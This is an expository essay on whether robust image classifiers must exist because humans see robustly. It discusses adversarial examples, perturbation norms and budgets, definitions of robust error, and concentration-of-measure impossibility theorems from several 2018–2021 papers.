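# Whether robust image classifiers must exist because humans see robustly

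## The question and the argument from human vision

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture, stored as a grid of numbers, and returns the name of a class such as "panda" or "school bus". Most classifiers in use are neural networks, which are large formulas whose weights are tuned on labelled photographs until the answers match the labels. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported that a hardly perceptible change to a photograph can make such a network misclassify it, and that the same change can fool a second network trained on different photographs. An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier give a wrong answer. People seem to have no trouble with these images. Many researchers infer that a classifier that resists such changes to natural images must be possible, because human vision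 already resists them. This inference depends on a claim about human vision that nobody has been able to check in full.

The usual illustration is a photograph of a panda that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave to GoogLeNet, an image network built at Google. GoogLeNet labelled it "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They then raised or lowered the pixel values by 0.007, which on GoogLeNet's scale is the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, and GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. To a person the two pictures look the same. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, point out that people recognise nothing meaningful in the added pattern even when it is magnified enough to be visible.

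The pattern comes from the network itself. Let J(θ, x, y) be the network's error on an image x with correct label y, where θ stands for all its weights. Calculus gives, for each value in the image, the direction in which a small nudge raises that error. The list of these directions and their strengths is the gradient, and the attack nudges every value the harmful way by the same amount ε:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

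Goodfellow's team explains that such small nudges matter because their effects add up. Take a unit that multiplies each of n input values by a weight and sums the results. If the weights have average size m, nudging every input by ε in the direction of its weight moves the sum by εmn. This effect grows with n even though each nudge stays tiny, and a modest colour photograph has about 150,000 values. Random nudges of the same size mostly cancel out.

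An attack like this one, which uses full knowledge of the system and usually its gradient, is a white-box attack. In a transfer attack, the attacker designs an image on one system and tries it on another. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) describes how to do this without seeing inside the target: the attacker feeds it images, records its answers, trains a substitute network to imitate them, and attacks the substitute. The resulting images very often fool the target too. The difference matters for human vision because nobody can measure the gradient of a brain, so an attacker can so far use transfer attacks on people but not white-box attacks.

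The main defence is adversarial training, in which a network is trained on images perturbed to fool it. When Goodfellow and his co-authors tried this on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, their network's error rate on gradient-based adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks trained this way are called robustly trained, but according to *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022), they mostly resist only the kind of perturbation they were trained on.

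### How small is a small change?

The attacker's changes must be limited, since replacing a picture of a panda with one of a gibbon would also change the classifier's answer. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change an attacker may make to an image. The size of a change is commonly measured by its ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any one pixel value, or its ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes and so also depends on how many values the attacker changes. Pixel values are scaled to run from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), so one step in an 8-bit file is 1/255.

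Researchers report budgets in both norms, and the numbers are on very different scales. If all n values move by the same amount a, the ℓ2 size is a√n. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common size for networks trained on ImageNet (a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes), has three values per pixel, or 150,528 in all, so √n is about 388. A change of 4/255 in every value therefore has an ℓ2 size of about 6.1. An ℓ2 change of 30, spread evenly, is about 20/255 per value, five times as much. An image in CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, has only 3,072 values, so a change of 8/255 in every value has an ℓ2 size of about 1.7. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) mostly uses an ℓ2 budget of 36/255, or 0.14. On a CIFAR-10 image, that is a twelfth of 1.7, and less than one brightness step per value if the attacker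 spreads it evenly.

But the attacker need not spread the change evenly. On the larger image, an ℓ2 budget of 30 also allows changing 900 values from 0 to 1, enough to paint a white square of 17 × 17 pixels on a black background. An ℓ∞ budget of 20/255 rules out that square. Two budgets can match on average and still allow very different pictures, so "robust to small changes" means little without a specified norm and budget.

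### Robust accuracy, and why accuracy has to be in it

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, define the robust risk of a classifier f as

R(f, ε) = Pr₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ there is an x̄ with ‖x̄ − x‖₂ ≤ ε and f(x̄) ≠ y ]

Robust error is the probability that an attacker can make f misclassify a randomly drawn image x, with label y, using a change of at most ε. The attacker may also leave the image unchanged, so images that f already misclassifies count as errors. Robust accuracy is one minus robust error, the share of images that f classifies correctly under every change of at most ε.

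The word "any" makes this hard to measure, because when one attack fails, another might still succeed. Prach and Lampert note that computing a network's exact robust accuracy is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known and probably none exists. Researchers instead use the best attack they can run to get an upper bound and a mathematical certificate, where they can get one, for a lower bound.

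Robustness is easy to get without accuracy. No attack can change the answer of a classifier that outputs "dog" for every image. Pal and his co-authors give the example of a collection with 95% dogs and 5% cats, on which this classifier has a robust risk of 5% at every budget. On CIFAR-10, where the ten classes are equally common, a constant classifier is right only 10% of the time. So whether a robust classifier exists is an interesting question only if the classifier must also tell the classes apart, which a good overall score on an unbalanced collection does not guarantee.

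### Three rules for judging an answer

Once somebody has changed an image, "wrong" is ambiguous. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) lists three definitions in use, which differ in what they compare the classifier's new answer with. Under the original-label rule (the paper's "corrupted instance"), which R(f, ε) above follows, the new answer is right if it matches the label of the unchanged image. Under the same-answer rule ("prediction change"), the classifier is robust if its answer stays the same, whether or not that answer is right. Under the true-label rule ("error region"), the new answer is right if it matches what the changed image now shows.

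An example from Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, pulls the rules apart. They take an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch and replace the bird with a pineapple. The whole replacement has an ℓ2 size of 19, well inside a budget of 30. Random noise of the same ℓ2 size is imperceptible. Here is how three possible classifiers would fare on the pineapple picture:

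| Answer on the goldfinch photograph | Answer on the pineapple version | Original-label rule | Same-answer rule | True-label rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| goldfinch | goldfinch | right | robust | wrong |
| goldfinch | pineapple | wrong | not robust | right |
| pineapple | pineapple | wrong | robust | right |

On this image, a person behaves like the classifier in the middle row, which is how anyone would want a classifier to behave. Yet this behavior fails under two of the three rules.

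The rules agree when the classifier was right about the original and the change does not alter the true class. In most experiments, researchers assume the second condition and keep ε small enough to make it plausible. Elsayed's group scores an answer against the label that people gave the clean image, and states its assumption that the perturbations are too small to change the true class. Researchers rely on this assumption because, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) observes, the true-label rule is usually impossible to apply, since nobody has labelled the changed images.

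The assumption can fail badly. Tramèr's team took an MNIST network with a mathematical certificate of at least 87% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4. One of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand within that budget, trying to turn each into a different digit. The network agreed with a panel of human labellers on only 12% of the edited images. The certificate was correct under the rule that an image keeps its original label, but the edits had changed the digits. A budget of 0.4 is more than twelve times the 8/255 mentioned above for CIFAR-10, so this result does not show that the assumption fails at small budgets. However, the same paper cites a case in which an ℓ∞ change of 16/255 makes a photograph of a cat look like a shower-curtain print, and "shower curtain" is an ImageNet class.

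Diochnos and his co-authors point out that under the true-label rule, a classifier that always matches the truth has zero robust risk at any budget. If the truth about an image is whatever people see in it, people are perfectly robust by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. Elsayed and colleagues reject this definition of a mistake for that reason. An argument that starts from human robustness needs the original-label rule or the same-answer rule, with budgets too small to change the image's class. Otherwise, its main premise is either true by definition or, as in the goldfinch example, false.

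### The argument

With a norm and a budget ε fixed, the argument goes like this:

1. People classify natural images accurately.
2. Their answers survive every change within the budget.
3. A person's labelling is a function from images to classes, and some physical system computes it.
4. Therefore a classifier exists that is both accurate and robust on natural images at that budget.

The conclusion follows from the premises. If people are right about all but a share δ of images and never change an answer within the budget, their robust risk is at most δ. The third premise matters too, because defining a function by listing every image with its right answer doesn't show that any machine could compute it. A brain is a machine of limited size, so if it computes the function, then machines can. Goodfellow's paper extends this to neural networks through a standard theorem that a network with a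 single hidden layer can approximate any function as closely as one likes, given enough units.

Papers state the argument with very different degrees of confidence. Elsayed et al. write that if researchers knew conclusively that the brain resists a certain class of adversarial examples, this "would provide an existence proof for a similar ...". They compare this to object recognition, which researchers believed machines could do because brains do it, before any machine had done it. Pal et al. drop the "if" but qualify the claim, calling people a classifier with "very good (albeit imperfect)" robust accuracy against ℓ2-bounded attacks on natural images. They take this as a reason to look for the gap in theorems that seem to show robust classifiers cannot exist. *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (Dai and Gifford, 2021), for instance, calls sensitivity to small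 changes a fundamental property of classifiers.

Prach and Lampert make the strongest claim. They call classifiers of high robust accuracy "provably possible" and give the human visual system as the proof. They therefore set aside a popular explanation for why robust networks perform poorly, that no classifier is both accurate and robust, and look for the cause in the amount of training data. They cite no experiment on people at that point in the paper. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) is more careful. It says that, strictly speaking, nobody knows whether adversarial examples for people exist, but calls their existence "exceedingly unlikely". It does not count hard images, ambiguous images or visual illusions as adversarial examples, so the fact that illusions fool people is no objection to the second premise.

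The evidence seems to support Elsayed's conditional version of the claim. The stronger versions rest on the common experience of looking at a doctored photo of a panda and still seeing a panda. That experience is real, but it covers only a handful of images and attacks designed to fool a network rather than people.

Even if the conclusion is true, it does not provide a method for building a robust classifier. Pal's group also proves that robust classifiers exist for certain kinds of data, but notes that such results do not, in general, contain an algorithm for building one. The conclusion does not provide a training procedure either. The theorem that a network can represent a robust function does not establish that training will find it, as Goodfellow and his co-authors concede. Prach and Lampert construct problems where a robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, yet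 no learner can find a robust one from the available data. The conclusion also applies to only one norm and one perturbation budget at a time. A person who ignores a change of 4/255 to every pixel value will still change their answer if the image is altered to show a pineapple instead of the goldfinch.

Each premise also has its doubters.

The labels used to measure how accurately people classify images come from people themselves. Elsayed's team also thinks typical people may not be able to identify some ImageNet classes, such as "Chesapeake Bay retriever".

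The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which is difficult to establish because it covers every permitted version of a photograph. If each of the 150,528 values may move by up to four brightness steps either way, the number of permitted versions of a single photograph has more than 143,000 digits, and people have seen almost none of them. Transfer attacks did shift people's answers when the image appeared only briefly, but those attacks could change each value by 32 brightness steps or more, at least eight times the limit here. Elsayed and colleagues allow that people with unlimited time might be fundamentally more robust, or might remain highly vulnerable to attacks that an ordinary network is poorly suited to finding.

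On the third premise, it is unclear that a person has a single labelling function. The same person may label an image differently after a glance than after a long look. The eye also moves around the scene and sees less detail away from the centre of gaze, so it does not take in a fixed grid of pixels. Treating a person as a classifier therefore requires deciding which of their answers to count.

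## Theorems of 2018 that no classifier can be robust

In 2018, several research groups proved theorems that seem to contradict the argument from human vision. Each theorem starts from an assumption about how the data are distributed and concludes that small changes defeat every classifier, or at least every classifier that sometimes makes mistakes. The proofs do not depend on how the classifier works, so they cover both neural networks and people who label images. They all use a fact about geometry in many dimensions that is easiest to see on a sphere.

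### Concentration of measure and isoperimetry

The unit sphere in n dimensions consists of all lists of n numbers whose squares add up to 1. A globe has n = 3, and a CIFAR-10 image has n = 3,072 values. For a random point on the sphere, we can call one of its numbers its height above or below the equator. The n squares average 1/n, so a typical height is about 1/√n. On a globe that is 0.58, and random points turn up at every latitude. In 3,072 dimensions it is 0.018, and about 95% of all points lie within 0.036 of the equator. The same is true for any choice of equator.

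Now take the northern half and add every point within a distance ε of it, measured along the surface. On a globe, a margin of 0.1 raises the share covered from 50% to 55%. In 3,072 dimensions, the same margin leaves out fewer than one point in 7 million. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, use a known lower bound on the share covered:

1 − √(π/8) · exp(−(n−1)ε²/2)

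But a classifier's regions can have any shape, so it need not divide the sphere along an equator. Isoperimetry is the study of which shapes have the smallest boundary for their size. In the plane, that shape is the circle. On the sphere, among all sets that cover half the surface, a half sphere grows the least when one adds a margin around it. So nearly every point on the sphere lies close to any set that covers at least half of it, a fact known as concentration of measure. If a classifier labels at most half the sphere "cat", its other labels cover the rest, and nearly every point labelled "cat" is a short step from a point with a different label.

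Every point on the unit sphere has length 1, so a step of 0.1 is a tenth of the length. A mid-grey CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 length of about 28, and a tenth of that is 2.8. Changing every value by 8/255 moves the image somewhat less, an ℓ2 distance of 1.7.

### Two spheres, and why a few errors are enough

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) built an artificial task from this geometry in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, better known by its earlier title, *Adversarial Spheres*. Each input is a list of 500 numbers. Half of the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 and half over a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre, and the classifier must tell which sphere an input came from.

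They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million such points, and it made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. They then used the network's gradient to search for errors, starting from random points on the inner sphere and staying on that sphere so that the correct answer could not change. They found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting points. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart. When they repeated the training in fewer than 100 dimensions, the search found no errors.

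Their theorem explains how errors can be so rare and so close. Let μ be the share of the inner sphere that a classifier gets wrong. The errors are hardest to reach when they all sit together in a cap around one pole. But in 500 dimensions even a cap that covers 1% of the sphere extends almost to the equator, where nearly all the other points are. The average distance to the nearest error is therefore at most roughly

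Φ⁻¹(1−μ) / √n

where Φ⁻¹(1−μ) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a bell curve exceeds with probability μ. With n = 500, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of 0.10, and an error rate of one in 10 million gives 0.23. Making errors 100,000 times rarer only about doubles the distance. Gilmer's team trained 60 networks of three designs on this task, and the distances they measured were all close to the limit.

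The theorem does not cover a classifier that makes no errors, and one exists for this task. It computes the length of the input and answers "inner" if the length is below 1.15. A change smaller than 0.15 alters the length by less than 0.15, so no change of that size can fool it. Gilmer and colleagues trained a perfect classifier by giving unlimited data to a network whose units square their inputs, which makes its boundary a stretched sphere. When trained on only a million points, the same network made no mistakes on 20 million test points, but more than 300 of the boundary's 500 axes had the wrong length, and adversarial examples existed.

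This theorem uses the true-label rule, because it counts a point as an error when the classifier assigns it to the wrong sphere. If people define the truth, their error rate μ is 0 and the theorem does not apply to them. People do make mistakes if the truth is, for example, which animal stood in front of the camera. If someone erred on 5% of inputs spread evenly over a sphere in 3,072 dimensions, the average distance from an input to the nearest error would be at most 0.03, or 3% of the input's length. The paper does not discuss human vision, apart from a passing remark that networks can score well without a human level of understanding.

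Photographs and handwritten digits do not lie evenly on spheres, and the paper's test on MNIST suggests that this matters. The researchers constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contains 1% of the digits and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from a random digit. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance was 1.3. So a digit classifier could be about five times as robust without making fewer mistakes.

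In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) extended the result from spheres to every space in which measure concentrates. If a classifier errs on 1% of such a space, the points within a short distance of an error make up at least half of the space, and nearly all points lie within a short distance of that half. The theorem again uses the true-label rule and requires some initial errors. The paper leaves for future work the question of whether natural images form such a space.

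### A limit for perfect classifiers too

The theorems of Shafahi and colleagues also apply to classifiers that make no mistakes. They use the original-label rule.

The proof for the sphere starts with a class to which the classifier assigns at most half the sphere. A point is safe if the classifier labels it with this class and no point within ε has another label. By isoperimetry, the safe points cover at most √(π/8) · exp(−(n−1)ε²/2) of the sphere. The theorem assumes that the density of the class's images never exceeds V times the uniform density, so the safe region contains at most V times that fraction of the images. The remaining images of the class are either already misclassified or can be given another label by a change of at most ε.

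Pal and colleagues write the resulting lower bound on the share of such images as

1 − αβ · exp(−(n−1)ε²/2)

where α is the peak density of the class and β is a constant that depends on the number of dimensions. For n = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, the exponent is −3,071 × 0.01 / 2, or about −15.4, and the exponential is about 2 × 10⁻⁷. If αβ is 1, the classifier fails on all but about two images in 10 million. If αβ is a million, it still fails on at least 79%. Once αβ exceeds roughly 5 million, the bound falls below zero and gives no information. At ε = 0.05 this already happens at about 47.

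Five million sounds like a lot of crowding, but in thousands of dimensions it is very little. This is easier to see in Shafahi's second theorem, which covers the cube of all images with pixel values between 0 and 1. There the bound for ℓ2 changes is

1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

where U is the peak density of the class compared with an even spread over the cube. (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, corrected a misprint in the exponent.) For an ℓ2 budget of 1.7, the bound gives no information once U exceeds about 150,000. A class passes that limit if six particular pixels, with three colour values each, always fall in the brighter half of their range, as they might in pictures taken against a white sky. That restriction alone makes U at least 2¹⁸, or 262,144. For an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, this form of the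 bound gives no information even for a class spread perfectly evenly over the cube. Shafahi's team has a tighter version for classes that take up only a small part of the cube.

Pal's group constructed a case where Shafahi's bound gives no information and a robust classifier exists. The images of one class lie in a cap of the sphere, within 0.1 of a single point, and their density rises without limit towards that point. The other class covers the rest of the sphere evenly. A classifier that separates the cap from the rest with a flat cut is robust. The construction is needed because a bound that gives no information does not by itself show that a robust classifier exists.

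Even when the theorem does apply, the original-label rule can count correct answers as failures. Suppose the true classes are the northern and southern halves of the sphere. In 3,072 dimensions nearly every point lies within 0.1 of the equator, so an attacker can move nearly every point across it. A perfect classifier then changes its answer because the point has changed class, as the goldfinch did when it became a pineapple, but the rule counts the new answer as wrong. If photographs were like this, a faint change would turn most pictures of cats into genuine pictures of something else. Nobody's experience of photographs suggests this, which is a reason to doubt that natural images are spread out in the way the theorem requires.

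Shafahi and colleagues tested whether high dimension makes classifiers easier to fool. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, and proved that doubling the width and height exactly doubles the ℓ2 change needed to fool every classifier. The image's ℓ2 norm also doubles, so the larger digits are no easier to attack in principle. Ordinary networks were nevertheless much easier to fool on the larger digits, while robustly trained networks behaved as the proof predicts. The ordinary networks' extra weakness therefore came from their training.

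Shafahi's team then compared digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels with CIFAR-10 photographs. The two datasets have the same number of classes and almost the same number of values per image. Networks were far easier to fool on the photographs, with or without adversarial training. The team attributes at least part of the gap to photographs being more spread out than digits, with a lower peak density. This is plausible, but animals and vehicles are also harder to tell apart than digits, which could produce the same gap. They concede that nobody can know the exact distribution of real images, and call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed". They do not discuss what their theorems imply for human vision.

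### Images from a smooth generator

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, instead assume that a generative model produces the images. The model draws a list z of d random numbers, each from a bell curve, and a function g turns the list into a picture, as in many image-making networks. They also assume that g is smooth, so a small change to z makes only a small change to the picture. In the simplest case, moving z by a distance t moves the picture by at most L·t, for some constant L.

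Measure concentrates for lists of bell-curve numbers much as it does on the sphere. A classifier of pictures also divides up the lists z, and a short step from most lists leads to one whose picture gets a different answer. Since g is smooth, that step is a small change to the picture as well. If no class makes up more than half of the images, the share of images on which a change of size η or less alters the answer is at least

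1 − √(π/2) · exp(−(η/L)²/2)

At η = 2L this comes to 83%. Whether 2L is a small change depends on d, the number of random inputs. The typical length of z is about √d. If the pictures are scaled to that length and L = 1, a change of 2L is a fifth of a picture's length when d is 100 and a fiftieth when d is 10,000.

The theorem uses the same-answer rule. In its basic form, it concerns changes that produce another image the generator can make. Such a change might turn the picture of a 3 into a good picture of an 8, and a person who then says "8" counts as fooled. The adversarial pattern on the panda is different because it is noise that no camera would record. Fawzi and his co-authors call robustness to the first kind of change "in-distribution" and robustness to arbitrary changes "unconstrained".

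A 2018 theorem shows that any classifier can be modified to resist arbitrary changes at least half as large as the in-distribution changes the original resists, meaning changes that lead to another producible image. The modified classifier finds the producible image nearest to its input and gives the original classifier's answer for that image. If an attacker moves a producible image by r, the nearest producible image is at most r from the result, and so at most 2r from the starting image. This matters for the human case because it rules out one kind of impossibility result. For data of this sort, no theorem about all classifiers can show that natural-looking changes are harmless while much smaller artificial ones always succeed.

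Fawzi and colleagues tested the bound with generators that took 100 random inputs and were trained on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers. The table shows how large a change, as a share of the typical image's length, is enough to alter the answer on a quarter of the images.

| Data and network | Error rate | Limit for any classifier | Measured, in-distribution | Measured, unconstrained |
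|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ResNet-101 | 4.2% | 36% | 3.1% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 3.9% | 10% | 0.59% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10, robustly trained Wide ResNet | 16.0% | 10% | 0.83% | 0.20% |

All three networks are far less robust than the limit allows. On CIFAR-10, arbitrary changes a fiftieth the size of the limit can fool the robustly trained network. So the theorem does not explain most of these networks' weakness, and it allows for a much more robust classifier, possibly a person. The limits also depend on how well the generator imitates real photographs. The group proves that an imperfect generator loosens the bound on average robustness by no more than its distance from the real distribution, but it had to estimate the smoothness of g from samples.

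Another of their theorems concerns two classifiers that disagree on a share δ of the images. The same change fools both on at least the share of images that the bound gives for one, minus 2δ. A person and a network that disagree on 5% of such images would therefore share an adversarial change of size 2L on at least 73% of them.

### The dilemma for human vision

Of the three groups, only Fawzi's applies its result to people. If a smooth generator with many random inputs produces natural images, then small changes can fool people on any classification task. If people do resist small changes, no such generator can describe natural images. The group does not choose between these possibilities. It notes that its own generators, which have 100 random inputs, do not lead to a contradiction, because people can be robust within the limits these generators give.

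The same reasoning applies to the other theorems. They require a function that gives every image an answer, and the third premise of the argument from human vision is that a person's labelling is such a function. Looking longer, moving one's eyes or having a better brain only changes which function it is, so the theorems still apply. Answering "I don't know" doesn't help much either, because, as Shafahi and colleagues point out, an attacker can then push images into the "don't know" region. So for each theorem, either people are not robust at its budget and under its rule, or natural images do not satisfy its assumptions. For Gilmer's theorem, a third possibility is that people make no errors, which is true only if people define the right answer.

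The assumptions look like the weaker side. Nobody has shown that photographs spread out as these theorems require, and there is some evidence against it. When Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues put estimates from real image classes into Shafahi's bound for the cube, the result was below zero. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) concluded from several datasets that concentration of measure is not the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable. Such evidence has to come from the images themselves. Pal's group takes human robustness as a sign that natural images crowd into a small volume, which is a fair inference, but using that crowding to defend human robustness against the theorems would be circular.

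Rejecting assumptions about the distribution of natural images doesn't answer Dai and Gifford, who claim a bound that holds for the set of all digital images, whatever that distribution is. They conclude that the bound "must also apply to the human visual system".

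## A universal bound applied to a person labelling images

Dai and Gifford avoid assumptions about photographs by counting images. They take every image that a file of a given size can hold, weight them equally, and ask how many images in a class are close to an image with a different label.

### Every possible image as a point

A 224 × 224 colour image has n = 150,528 values, each with 256 possible levels at 8 bits, so the number of possible images has more than 362,000 digits. Dai and Gifford arrange these images in a Hamming graph, in which each point is an image and a line links two images that differ in exactly one value. The fewest steps from one image to another equals the number of values that differ, however large each difference is. Researchers call this number the ℓ0 size of a change.

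A classifier labels every point, and a class is the set of points with the same label. Dai and Gifford call a class "interesting" if it contains at least one image and no more than half of all possible images. At most one class can be larger than that. They chose the word "interesting" because a random image looks like television static, so a class that large consists largely of static.

Their first theorem concerns the images in an interesting class that keep their label under every change to c√n + 2 values, where c is any positive number. These images make up less than this share of the class:

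2 · exp(−2c²)

With c = 1.63 the share is 1%. Since √n is about 388, an attacker can move more than 99% of the images out of any interesting class by changing 634 values or fewer, which is 0.4% of the total. If the attacker changes whole pixels, 367 of the 50,176 are enough. An image ten times as wide and as tall has a hundred times as many values but requires only ten times as many changes, so the proportion of values changed falls to 0.04%.

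The proof starts from the images deep inside a class, those more than 634 steps from any image with another label. Adding every image within 634 steps of this deep set gives a larger set that still lies inside the class, so it contains at most half of all images. Isoperimetry also applies to the Hamming graph, and it implies that growing such a set by 634 steps multiplies its size at least a hundredfold. The deep set is therefore less than 1% of the class.

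A simpler case shows where the square root comes from. If every value is either black or white, a random image is like 150,528 coin tosses. The number of white values averages 75,264 and typically differs from that by about 194, which is half the square root of n. Among images that are less than half white, hardly any fall short of half by more than 634 values, so turning 634 black values white moves nearly all of them out of that class.

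That class comes from a very crude classifier, which adds up all the values and labels the image "dark" or "bright". Dai and Gifford use the same classifier on ordinary 8-bit images to show that their theorem can't be improved much. They prove that at least half of its "dark" images keep their label under any change to 46 values. The theorem rules out any interesting class in which half of the images keep their label under any change to 325 values. Both numbers grow with the square root of n, so a better theorem about all classifiers could lower the 325 only by a constant factor.

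### Bit depth and the ℓ2 norm

For ℓ2 changes the number of bits per value, b, matters as well. An interesting class has fewer than 2 · exp(−c²/2) of its images safe from every change of ℓ2 size

c + 2√n / 2ᵇ

The proof treats each digital image as a small box in the continuous cube of all images and applies isoperimetry to the cube. The first term of the bound, c, is the distance an attacker needs in the cube. The second accounts for rounding to the available levels at the start and the end. For 99% of the images, c is 3.26 and the rounding term is 3.03 at 8 bits, for a total of about 6.3. Two random images of this size are typically about 158 apart, so the change is about 4% of that distance.

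With a single bit per value, this formula is useless. The limit then comes from the first theorem and is 25, the ℓ2 size of 634 full changes from black to white. At 16 bits the limit is 3.3, and more bits barely lower it. Finer levels help the attacker, who can spread a small change over many values instead of making the large jumps that a coarse scale requires. Dai and Gifford therefore conclude that greater bit depth reduces robustness in *Fundamental limits on the robustness of image classifiers*, the version of the work accepted by the machine-learning conference ICLR.

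A change of 6.3 spread evenly over the image is about four brightness steps per value, but the theorem does not guarantee an even spread. It gives no useful limit for the ℓ∞ norm, because the bound rises to 1, the whole range from black to full brightness. One of Dai and Gifford's examples shows that no universal limit holds at the usual ℓ∞ budgets. The classifier in this example only checks whether a single value in the image is below one half. With a budget of 4/255, an attacker can change its answer on only about 3% of all images. A theorem about all classifiers has to cover this one, even though it is useless for recognising anything.

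### A person in a room

Dai and Gifford use a thought experiment to show how a person can supply one fixed answer for each image. A person sits in a room with a monitor and labels each image that appears or leaves it unlabelled. A memory of past answers ensures that a repeated image gets the same answer. The room as a whole takes in an image and returns an answer, so it is a classifier in the theorem's sense.

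A person would leave almost every possible image unlabelled, because almost all of them are static. The images the person would label therefore make up less than half of the total and together count as one interesting class, so changing 634 values is enough to turn more than 99% of them into images the person would leave unlabelled. Dai and Gifford treat a label as a stand-in for meaning and conclude that the meaning of most meaningful images arises from tiny fluctuations.

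The theorem requires a fixed function of the pixels, and a person in this room may not be one. Eye movements cause little difficulty, since the person still gives one answer at the end. Viewing distance is a bigger problem. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) includes a blended image of Albert Einstein and Marilyn Monroe, with an invitation to view it from different distances or to squint. Which face a viewer sees depends on where they stand, so the label depends on both the pixels and the distance. Fixing the positions of the chair and the monitor removes this difficulty, and the theorem then applies separately to each position of the chair.

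People who change their minds are a bigger problem. The memory keeps the answers consistent for one image but not across near-duplicates. Suppose an animal looks equally like a husky and a wolf, and the person picks between them at random. Two versions of the picture that differ in a single value may then get different labels, although the person cannot tell them apart, and the theorem counts both versions as fragile. Recording the person's most frequent answer instead of the first would remove the randomness, but a change that shifts "husky" from 51% of answers to 49% would still change the label.

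Dai and Gifford concede a similar point about machines. Their results cover hard decisions, and they leave for later work the graded decisions that the vision model behind a classifier may make. So the theorem does apply to the person in the room, but the change of label it guarantees need not come with any noticeable change in what the person sees. The third premise of the argument from human vision is therefore fairly easy to grant once someone fixes the viewing conditions and a way of recording answers. For the same reason, a failure of robustness in the recorded answers is weaker evidence about human vision than it might seem.

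### Line drawings as small changes

Dai and Gifford have in mind changes that affect few pixels but are easy to see. They don't claim that invisible patterns like the one on the panda fool people. The number of pixels in their theorem grows in proportion to the image's width, as does the number needed to draw a line across the image. They draw the outline of a parachute over a photograph and over pure static, and in both cases a viewer sees a parachute that was not there before and is right to report it. They infer that a vision system aligned with human vision "ought not be robust to small perturbations" of this kind.

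The parachute example shows that people do not ignore every small change. A few strokes can change what a picture shows, so the second premise of the argument from human vision is false at an ℓ0 budget of a few hundred pixels. But the theorem requires moving images out of a class, and the parachute only adds something to a picture. A cat in a photograph is still visible after a parachute is sketched on it, and it is hard to think of any 367 pixels whose change would stop a person from seeing the cat. Erasing a few strokes can move an image out of its class when its content is itself a few strokes, such as a doodle or a faint shape in static.

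Dai and Gifford tested the erasing case on networks. They trained three on MNIST digits and three on sketches from Quick Draw, a collection of people's doodles, after setting a random quarter, third or half of each image's pixels to white. They flipped one pixel at a time, using the gradient to estimate which flip would be most damaging, until the network's label changed. In all six networks, the flipped pixels landed on the strokes of the drawing far more often than random flips would. When static surrounds a drawing, the changes that fool a network can therefore be changes to the drawing itself. The researchers compared the flips with the known strokes, not with people's answers, so the test supports the analogy with human vision but does not measure how people respond.

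The ℓ2 norm leaves a gap, which Dai and Gifford admit. A black line of 367 pixels on a white background changes 1,101 values by the full range and has an ℓ2 size of 33, five times the limit of 6.3. A line only about 48 brightness steps darker than a plain background would have an ℓ2 size of 6.3, and anyone could see it. In larger images, a line must be fainter to stay within the limit, because it covers more pixels while the limit, with very fine brightness levels, stays at about 3.3 for an image of any size. In an image ten times as wide, a line of the same relative length could differ from its background by only about eight steps, which would be easy to miss in a photograph. Dai and Gifford note that people are very sensitive to certain small cues but offer no general account of which small ℓ2 changes would alter what people see, which only experiments on people can supply.

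### Photographs among all possible images

The bound covers 99% of the images in a class when every possible image counts equally, so photographs could all belong to the remaining 1%. A photograph stays recognisable under random static of up to 32 brightness steps per value, so all the grainy versions of a cat picture are in the class a person calls "cat". They outnumber the versions with at most four steps of static by a factor with about 129,000 digits, leaving aside very dark and very bright areas, where values have less room to change. Even these grainy pictures are probably rare compared with images in the class so noisy that a person can only just make out a cat. It is unsurprising that a small change can move most of those noisier images out of the class.

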